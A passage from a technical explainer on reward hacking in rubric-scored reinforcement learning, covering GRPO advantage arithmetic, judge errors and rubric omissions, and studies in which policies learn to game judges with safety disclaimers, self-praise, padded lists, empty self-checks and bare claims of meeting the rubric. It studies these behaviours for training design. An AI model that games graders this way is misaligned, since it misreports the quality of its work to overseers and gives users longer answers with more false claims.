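# Gaming judge-scored rubric items in reinforcement learning, and keeping auxiliary rewards out of the baseline

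## Rubric rewards, judges and group baselines

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores rather than on examples to copy. Language models usually go through it after they have learned to write from a large body of text. The model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can score the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. For answers that such a program can't score, such as an explanation of a diagnosis, developers often use a second language model, which scores the answer against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Some training runs use both kinds of score, and a model in such a run can learn to collect points from the rubric without getting better at the task.

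### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most work on rubric rewards. A GRPO training step works as follows.

1. The policy writes several complete responses to the same prompt. They differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to its current probabilities. Together they form a *group*.
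2. A scorer gives each response a number, its *reward*.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse the response did than the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

GRPO computes the advantage of response *i* from the rewards of the whole group:

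$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a problem, two with the right answer and two with a wrong one, and the scorer gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 1, −1, −1. (Code that computes the standard deviation with *n* − 1 gives ±0.87 instead, which makes no substantive difference.) Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a pointless paragraph in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

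If only one of the four is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO also restrains changes to the policy by limiting the credit for shifting a token's probability in a single step and by penalising the policy for drifting from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* puts the drift penalty outside the reward, so the advantage depends only on the scores.

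### Why subtract a baseline

The *baseline* is the amount the algorithm subtracts from a response's reward. In GRPO it is the group's mean reward. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Without a baseline, the update pushes up all four, including the worst, because every reward is positive. It pushes the best response hardest, and over very many samples that difference would win out. But a training step sees only a handful of responses, so which responses become more likely depends heavily on which ones the policy happened to write. Subtracting the mean of 0.8 leaves 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, so the update pushes the best response up and the worst down. The need for a baseline is less obvious with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, because even without one the update would push up only the two correct responses.

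Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the noise to this reliance on small sets of random responses, and adds that it gets worse when most rewards are 0 or 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that subtracting a baseline changes what the score measures, from how good the outcome was to how good it was compared with what was expected.

A baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update, as long as it does not depend on the response being scored. The group mean slightly violates this condition because it includes that response's own reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this is harmless when the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. They compare the group mean with a baseline that meets the condition, the average reward of the *other* responses.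 In the 1, 1, 0, 0 group, the other responses average 1/3 for a correct response, which gives it an advantage of 2/3. The group mean gives it 1/2, or three quarters as much. The advantage of a wrong response shrinks by the same factor, from −2/3 to −1/2. This constant factor only makes the steps a little shorter, and the learning rate can make up for it.

*CoRPO* (2025) points out that the group mean measures a response against the policy's other responses, not against an absolute standard of correctness. If the rewards in a group are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, GRPO strongly reinforces the best response even though it is still bad. This can happen with graded scores, which rubrics produce. It cannot happen when the only rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, because a wrong response can then never score above the mean.

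### What a rubric looks like

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a prompt, each covering one aspect of quality such as correctness, completeness or safety. A *rubric item* is one of these criteria, which a response either meets or does not. The *judge* is the language model that decides which items a response has met during training.

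Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, print a complete rubric for a short algebra problem. Two nonzero numbers satisfy *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4, and the task is to find *xy* + 1/(*xy*). The answer is 10. The rubric has six items, here in paraphrase:

- Suggested step: multiply the two equations, which gives a product of 12.
- Suggested step: expand the product to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*).
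- Suggested step: subtract the 2 and state that the result is 10.
- Pitfall: expand the product wrongly, above all by losing the 2.
- Bonus: get to the result through the product, without solving for *x* or *y*.
- Answer: the final value is 10.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5, a strong model, to write such rubrics by comparing correct and flawed solutions to the same problem. During training, the judge receives the problem, the rubric items, and the policy's solution and final answer, then marks each item true or false. For a pitfall, "true" means the solution contains the mistake, so it loses credit.

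A program could check only the last item. The others concern the solution's method, and they are not independent, because a solution that follows the three suggested steps also earns the bonus without any further insight.

Judges also make mistakes. When two of the paper's authors marked 664 item verdicts by hand, they agreed with the judge on 89.3% of them. Some errors are systematic. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, language-model judges tend to favor longer responses and text they wrote themselves, and they have difficulty grading problems they cannot solve.

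### From verdicts to a single score

A list of verdicts is not yet a reward. The best-known way of making it one comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each item *j* has a weight *w*, and the judge's verdict *c* is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response has earned:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

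Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. Dividing by the total keeps scores comparable across rubrics of different lengths. In their experiments, essential items have a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. Pitfall items have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively, so a response earns the credit by avoiding the error.

For example, one of their medical rubrics grades answers to the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. It has two essential items (the right formula and the right dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that meets every item except the dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A terse response that only meets both essential items and avoids the pitfall scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. The instructions for writing these rubrics describe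 an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but a weighted sum does not enforce that. The response with the wrong dose scores higher, and GRPO would favour it if the two were in the same group.

The alternative is implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric, with each item's category, and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The training code rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can give a very low rating for a wrong dose alone. The drawback is that we can't tell how much each item contributes to the reward. Under explicit aggregation, we know that each important item in the bicarbonate rubric adds 0.7/5.3, or about 0.13.

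Gunjal and colleagues tried both on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with rubrics written by language models that could see a reference answer. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with rewards from a judge that had no rubric, it improved the score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, by up to a relative 31%. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%. The GPQA-Diamond result is probably more trustworthy, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, and a policy that had learned to write what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done well there too.

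Later papers still use the weighted score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains on the same normalised sum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also allows negative weights for faults and gives credit for each fault the judge does not find.

### The rubric as the whole reward, or as an addition

Gunjal and colleagues use the rubric as the only source of reward in their medical and scientific experiments, as is usual when no program can check the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues do the same. This kind of training rewards a policy only for satisfying the judge.

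The *main reward* is the score for what training is meant to achieve, such as a correct final answer or code that passes its tests. In mathematics and programming, a program can usually compute it. An *auxiliary reward* is any further score that developers add to influence how the policy does the task. The algebra rubric above is an auxiliary reward, because Xie and colleagues check the final answer against the known solution and use the judge's verdicts as an additional signal on the individual steps.

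Gunjal and colleagues note that a checkable answer is formally a rubric with one item. But a policy can fool a judge much more easily than it can fool a program that compares the final answer with 10. A run with a main reward therefore has a signal that the judge's errors do not affect, and designers can try to protect it. When the rubric is the whole reward, there is no such signal.

### Reward hacking

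*Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the measured reward while performance on the intended goal stays the same or gets worse. In the standard example, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. The paper proves that, over all policies that act partly at random, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. No judge's score ranks all policies exactly as true quality does, so every rubric reward is hackable in principle, though the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find a policy that exploits this.

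*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's score into the true quality of the response, the judge's biases, and random noise. It defines hacking as a rise in the average contribution of the biases while average true quality stays flat or falls.

*Gaming an item* is narrower than reward hacking. A response games a rubric item when it gets the credit without the quality the item was written to capture, for instance by announcing a check of the result and then only repeating the result. A policy can game one item and still improve overall. Gaming becomes reward hacking when training mostly increases this kind of credit.

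The simplest way to train on a main and an auxiliary reward is to add them into one number, a *mixed reward*, and compute the group's mean and standard deviation from the sums. Xie and colleagues argue that errors in the rubric scores then enter the baseline, so gaming the rubric can inflate a response's advantage. They argue that computing a separate advantage from each reward removes the incentive. The question is whether separation removes the gain from a gamed item or only changes its size. If the gain remains, the next question is how much other measures can reduce it, such as smaller weights or rubric credit only for correct answers.

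## What makes a rubric item easy to game

Whether a response games an item depends on three yes-or-no facts. Let *q* be 1 if the response has the quality that the item's author wanted, *m* be 1 if the response meets the item as worded, and *c* be 1 if the judge gives credit. The response games the item when *c* = 1 and *q* = 0. The probability of this is the sum of two parts:

$$P(c{=}1,\,q{=}0) = \underbrace{P(c{=}1,\,m{=}0,\,q{=}0)}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{P(c{=}1,\,m{=}1,\,q{=}0)}_{\text{rubric omission}}$$

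A *judge error* occurs when the judge credits a response that does not meet the item. If the judge applies the item correctly but its wording leaves out what matters, the failure is a *rubric omission*. An omission can also occur when no other item penalises a fault that comes with meeting this one. A better judge makes fewer errors, but fixing omissions requires different items.

A small change in an item's wording can turn a judge error into a rubric fault. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy's response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, so the judge made an error by giving credit. If the item had read "considers the patient's location", giving credit would have been defensible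 and the rubric would have been at fault.

Almost any item can be gamed with the right text. An item is *easy* to game if the policy can produce such text more easily than a good answer. That depends on the policy and the judge as well as the item, so an item can work well in one training run and fail in another.

### Credit for missing content

Fan and Yoon tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the content an item requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each, one with only the required content removed and one with only the surrounding generic statements removed. When the required content was removed, GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of its original credits and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When the generic statements were removed, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore reduced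 GPT-4o-mini's credits by only 11 percentage points more than removing the generic statements did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some responses, but that probably doesn't explain most of the remaining credit.

A judge can make such errors without the policy learning to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues measured whether the policy does exploit them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the responses against the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts were not used in training.

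On responses from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of item verdicts in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were items it wrongly credited. In science it wrongly credited 19.8% of items and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. Under the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are cautious because approval from one panel judge was enough to clear an item. In science, most of the weak judge's new credits were already wrong at the first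 measurement, so gaming was present early in training.

The policies also improved at first. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and later lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The share of wrong new credits rose by about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for those with 7 billion.

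Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between their runs are weak evidence. But *Rubric Dropout* reports the same divergence with another policy, Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the score from the training judge rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong credits by the kind of mistake:

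- In 36%, the item had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge treated something as stated that the response had left unsaid, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or text on the right topic, in place of the exact claim.

The judges were told to give credit only when a response satisfied every part of an item, but their most common mistake was still giving credit when a part was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more of what the judges already misread, so it did not need new tricks. An item that requires both a recommendation and the reason for it can therefore be gamed under either judge, though far less often under the strong one.

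### Items about presence and items about correctness

Two items from these medical rubrics show how much the wording matters. One requires that the answer "lists at least three symptoms" of a disease, which the judge checks by finding three symptoms in the text. The other requires that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements, so the judge has to check every claim. Adding a sentence can help a response meet the first item and will hardly ever hurt it, but each added claim is another chance to fail the second.

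Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that require correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. The researchers suggest this is because rubric writers can list what an answer should contain, but can't list all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

The table compares the policy before and after medical training with the strong judge.

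| Kind of item | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of symptoms, causes, etc. | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

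Some presence items are easier to game than others. Advice to see a doctor fits at the end of almost any medical answer, and the share of disclaimer items that were met more than doubled. A "specific statement" item contains the correct fact, for instance that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A response can meet it only by stating that fact, so unless the judge errs, the credit is for something true. These items make up about half of the total weight, so the figure of 90.2% overstates how much of the reward could be gained through easy additions.

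The three panel models then compared responses from the trained and original policies. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. A weak judge cannot explain this reversal, since the same models made both comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 7, and without the rubric, they rated the trained policy higher than the original for completeness (5.63 against 4.56) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85), relevance (4.82 against 5.91) and conciseness (2.80 against 5.71). The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

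This is good evidence of rubric omission, but the instructions for the comparison without a rubric made a loss more likely. Under those instructions, a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer, and the rating for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence items tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but not a larger share of wrong claims (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. That is still bad for a patient who acts on a false claim, but it doesn't show that the policy's individual claims became less reliable.

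The quality of the judge mattered too. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points. Even the strong judge made some errors, so omissions from the rubric explain only part of the drop that remained with that judge.

A response can also make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones, as with the wrong dose in the bicarbonate example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) counts this as reward hacking when a policy learns to rely on it.

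### Which shortcuts a policy finds first

In an ordinary run, nobody can tell which of a judge's many biases led it to give credit wrongly, so Wang, Hao and colleagues planted the biases themselves. Their model of a judge's score includes the response's true quality, which nobody can observe, so their test environment, CHERRL, substitutes an ordinary rubric score from one judge. A second judge checks only for a planted feature, and responses that have it get a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers can track the two parts separately.

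Each run had one of four planted features: particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the response's own quality, or a fixed format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either medical conversations or instruction-following tasks. The start of hacking was dated to the step by which the total reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

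| Planted feature | Medical conversations | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | step 68 | not exploited |
| Particular words | step 91 | step 116 |
| Fixed format | not exploited | step 301 |
| Self-praise | step 460 | step 478 |

Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the order to how each feature related to good answers early in training. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds in an unsuccessful one. For warm closings in medical answers the ratio was 1.02, so the feature was about equally common in both. For self-praise it was 0.57 in medicine and 0.53 in instruction following. Training towards the rubric score therefore discouraged self-praise at first, and the policy took longer to learn that it was rewarded. Particular words in instruction following had the highest ratio (1.09) but came third, so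 the match is imperfect, and there were only six runs.

The size of the bonus mattered less than the choice of feature. Doubling the bonus to 1.0 moved the start from step 91 to step 70 for particular words in medicine, and from step 301 to step 262 for the fixed format.

Once a policy had found a feature, the feature spread faster if the policy could write it easily. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time, the warm closings in 99% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the fixed format in only 66%. In the medical run, particular words went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps, while the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

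Self-praise was the shortcut that took longest to find, and it did the most damage. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bonus raised it to 47.4. On a test of instruction following, the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus and rose to 33.3 without a planted bonus.

A planted bonus is cruder than a natural bias because it is worth half the maximum rubric score and the second judge looks for nothing else, so the step numbers won't apply to ordinary runs. The order is more informative. It suggests that a policy will first game the items it can satisfy with something it already writes in good answers and can easily write more often. Generic items such as "well-organized" fit this description. *Rubric Dropout* adds that these items recur across prompts, so a shortcut that works for one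 prompt works for all of them.

### Responses that claim to meet the rubric

Self-praise came late in CHERRL because the policy rarely combined it with a good answer. A policy can also learn such a habit before reinforcement learning begins. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate responses from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the rubric score. They then trained the policy with reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

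After 600 steps, the policy often described an answer instead of giving one. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint on how close particles may be. The policy wrote that its response presented the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. This response received the full score of 1.000. A response from a differently trained policy did supply formulas and received 0.648.

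To measure how much such claims had inflated the scores, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched 4,096 responses from step 600 for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the rubric. The search flagged 3,082 (75.2%). The same judge then regraded only the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that supported each credit for content. With the other scores unchanged, the mean over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer, and this lowered the mean to 0.40. Across both steps, the regraded responses lost an average of 0.57 each.

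Nearly all of this loss came from the changed instructions, so the same judge could detect many of its own errors once it had to look for evidence. Some of the loss may be unfair to honest answers, because the regrading was stricter in general. The comparison run does little to settle this, because the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses and the judge therefore regraded very few. Its mean score barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889. In that run, the policy had first been trained by on-policy distillation, which means it learned from the larger model's token probabilities on the policy's own responses.

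The difference between 75.2% and 1.7% is more informative because both policies had the same kind of rubric and the same judge, but only one learned to make empty claims. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the responses it imitated already contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. In another run, they asked the larger model for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score. The policy that imitated these answers learned instead to write outlines full of instructions such as "Discuss" and "Provide". The search for outlines flagged 42.6% of its responses, and regrading lowered its mean score from 0.68 to 0.36.

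### A hard case: visible self-checking

Many rubrics give credit for checking the result. According to Xie and colleagues, a policy can raise its rubric score by visibly correcting itself and repeatedly verifying its work, without improving its answers. In their experiments, this led to solutions that kept rewriting and rechecking the same steps. But checking is also part of careful work, and useful checks can look like checks that only raise the score.

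In the algebra problem from the previous section, where *x* + 1/*y* = 3, *y* + 1/*x* = 4 and the value of *xy* + 1/(*xy*) is 10, a policy might end its solution with "Let me verify: 12 − 2 = 10, so the result is confirmed." This only repeats the last step. If the policy had dropped the 2 when expanding the product and arrived at 12, an equally empty check would have confirmed 12. A useful check would solve for the numbers, for example *x* ≈ 2.725 and *y* ≈ 3.633, and put them into the expression, which gives 10 and would have exposed the mistake.

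If the item reads "verifies the final result", the repeated subtraction arguably meets it, so under the definition the credit comes from a rubric omission. If the item requires verification by a different method, the same credit is a judge error. *q* is hard to determine because the item's author wanted a check that could catch a mistake, and the text does not always show whether a check could do so.

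The outcome of a check doesn't show whether the check was real. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models recheck intermediate results in competition mathematics, and found that between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed earlier work. Suppressing rechecks that past experience marked as unnecessary cut token use by up to 20.3% and left accuracy about the same. Most of the rechecking was therefore unnecessary, but that doesn't make it fake, because a sound check of a correct step also only confirms it.

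A real check would find a mistake if there were one, and the policy would act on the result. To test the first condition, you can plant a wrong number in the solution and have the policy write a new check. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests the second by altering numbers in the earlier steps, leaving a correct self-check in place and asking the model for its answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the check and gave the wrong one.

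Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each step in a solution influenced the model's final answer. They altered the step's numbers and recorded how much the answer's probability changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The step's score was the average size of the two effects. For Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, more than 30% of the steps on a standard mathematics test scored 0.005 or less. Intermediate calculations were the most common kind of low-scoring step, but some were self-checks. A low score means that the model did not rely on the step. Since a mistaken check can also influence the answer, a high score does not show that the step was sound.

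When the correct answer is known, training can directly reward accurate checking. In *Trust, But Verify* (2025), the policy solves a problem and then judges its own solution, and a program rewards both the solution and the judgment based on the correct answer. This replaces a presence item ("checks its result") with a test of whether the policy judged its solution correctly. A policy that solves 90% of its problems can still game this reward by approving every solution without checking, because it will be right 90% of the time. The reward has to give enough weight to wrong solutions, which the policy can judge correctly only by actually checking.

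## How a gamed item raises a response's advantage

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a math problem. A and B reach the right answer, and C and D reach a wrong one. B and D also end with a flourish, a sentence that is presented as a check of the result but only repeats it, and the judge gives credit for it under a rubric item. A right answer earns a main reward of 1, the flourish earns 0.4, and the training code adds the two to get a mixed reward.

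| Response | Main reward | Rubric credit | Total | Advantage from the main reward alone | Advantage from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| B: right, flourish | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.30 |
| C: wrong, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.30 |
| D: wrong, flourish | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.56 |

The totals have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.54.

### The flourish gains and the plain answer loses

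The flourish adds 0.4/0.54, or 0.74, to B's lead over A and to D's lead over C. The mean doesn't affect these gaps because it is the same for all four responses. B's advantage rises from 1 to 1.30. The update still makes D less likely, but only a little more than half as strongly as it would without the rubric.

A's advantage falls, although neither its text nor its total has changed. The credit for B and D raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.7, so A's lead over the mean shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. Dividing that lead by the old standard deviation of 0.5 would give A an advantage of 0.6, but the standard deviation has also risen slightly, which lowers the advantage to 0.56. The update still makes A more likely, but it now reinforces B more than twice as strongly.

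Correctness counts for more than the flourish in this group. The right answers average 0.93 and the wrong ones −0.93, a difference of 1.86, while the flourish makes a difference of 0.74. The ratio is 1 to 0.4, as the developers set it. It stays the same in any group that has both right and wrong answers, as long as the flourish is equally common in both.

### Tied groups

A *tied group* is one in which every response has the same main reward. Suppose all four answers are right and two of them have the flourish. With the main reward alone, all four advantages would be zero. With the rubric added, the totals are 1, 1.4, 1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. A right answer without the flourish now has an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer had when there was no rubric.

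If the flourish earns only 0.01, the totals are 1, 1.01, 1 and 1.01. The standard deviation shrinks to 0.005, and the advantages are again −1, 1, −1 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches any remaining difference to the same size. (The developers of the coding model Composer 2 left out the division for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).)

The same thing happens when all four answers are wrong. The two with the flourish have an advantage of 1, so the update reinforces them as strongly as it would a right answer in an evenly split group. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) derives this effect for two wrong answers and a reward that falls with length. The shorter answer has a positive advantage and the longer answer has a negative one. The steepness of the length penalty cancels out, so it doesn't affect either advantage. With only two responses,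 the advantages stay at 1 and −1 however close the lengths are, so the paper's claim that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge is mistaken.

Advantages can be more extreme in larger groups. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) gives the example of eight right answers, one of which has a lower auxiliary reward than the rest. That answer's advantage is −2.47 whether it falls short by 0.01 or by 0.5. Without an auxiliary reward, a single wrong answer among seven right ones would also get −2.47, so the algorithm penalizes a trivial shortfall in style as much as the only mistake in a group.

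When a judge gives graded scores, such a small difference may not even reflect a difference in style. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits each reward into true quality and random noise. If the responses are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division scales that noise up to advantages of ordinary size. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, whose scores are graded and somewhat noisy, removing the division improved the quality and variety of the responses. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. A rubric judge's scores are more like those of the learned reward model.

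Tied groups become more common as the policy improves. If it solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are tied. All eight answers are right in 43% of groups at 90% accuracy, and in 66% of groups at 95% accuracy. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) treats this as a loss of signal, because training on the main reward stalls once nearly every group is tied. An auxiliary reward can supply a signal in tied groups, which can help or harm the policy.

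Leng and colleagues measured how often this happened when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with an extra reward for short responses. In the last 20 steps, 16% of the mathematics groups contained only right answers, so only length determined which of them were reinforced. They computed a separate advantage from each reward, but this changes little when only one reward varies within a group. A second run without the length reward scored 7.9 points higher on mathematics.

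In mathematics, wrong answers earned no credit for length, so the length reward could never rank a wrong answer above a right one. The damage probably came from how it ranked right answers against each other. Tied groups may not account for all of the 7.9 points, because some of that ranking took place in groups that also contained wrong answers, and the second run also dropped the auxiliary rewards for the other tasks. The writing score, however, was 5.3 points lower without auxiliary rewards.

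### Why a smaller weight barely helps in a tied group

Giving the rubric a smaller weight has almost no effect in a tied group, and Gwak and Ritter (2026) show why in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained a small model on competition problems without using the correct answers. A response earned a main reward of 1 if it agreed with the most common answer in its group and −1 otherwise. Responses that agreed also received an auxiliary score *b*, based on how certain the model was from token to token, with a weight *λ* of 0.1. A cap kept this adjustment within 0.05 in either direction, which is small compared with the gap of 2 in the main reward.

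When every response in the group agrees, the main reward is a constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. Only the auxiliary term remains. Its distance from the mean and its standard deviation are both proportional to *λ*, so dividing one by the other leaves almost nothing of the weight:

$$A_i = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b + \epsilon/\lambda}$$

Here *b̄* is the mean of the auxiliary scores and *s_b* is their standard deviation. The code adds the constant *ε* = 0.000001 to avoid dividing by zero. The weight *λ* appears only in the tiny term *ε*/*λ*.

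The next table shows the difference in advantage between a response with the flourish and an otherwise equal one without it.

| Credit for the flourish | Two of four answers right | All four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

Cutting the credit from 0.4 to 0.01 nearly eliminates the gain in the evenly split group but does not change it in the tied group. A developer who looked only at reward sizes would wrongly conclude that the item had become harmless.

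The weight does not cancel in these cases:

- **The main reward varies within the group.** It then contributes to the standard deviation, so a smaller auxiliary weight means a smaller auxiliary share of the advantage.
- **The weight is close to *ε*.** To halve the advantages in the tied group above, the credit for the flourish would have to be about 0.000002.
- **All the auxiliary scores are identical.** The advantages are then zero, whatever the weight.
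- **The algorithm limits the division.** *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) sets a minimum for the standard deviation once the policy succeeds at most attempts, so that a small reward for efficiency stays small.

The change from one column of the table to the other is gradual. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer, the main reward has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 in an evenly split group. A flourish worth 0.1 therefore changes the advantage by about 0.4, twice as much as in the evenly split group.

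A signal from tied groups can also be useful if the auxiliary score tracks real quality, since the main reward provides none there. Gwak and Ritter's best auxiliary score raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests by 2.08 percentage points over the same training without it, though they trained on only 30 problems. They also point out that responses can all agree on a wrong answer. With a gamed item, the tied group only trains the policy to write the flourish.

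### When a right answer has a negative advantage

In the first example, the plain right answer lost some of its advantage but kept a positive one. It can lose all of it. A response has a negative advantage whenever its total is below the group's mean. If a share *p* of the answers is right and the average rubric credit in the group is *r̄*, the mean is *p* + *r̄*. A plain right answer has a total of 1, so its advantage is negative when

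$$\bar r > 1 - p$$

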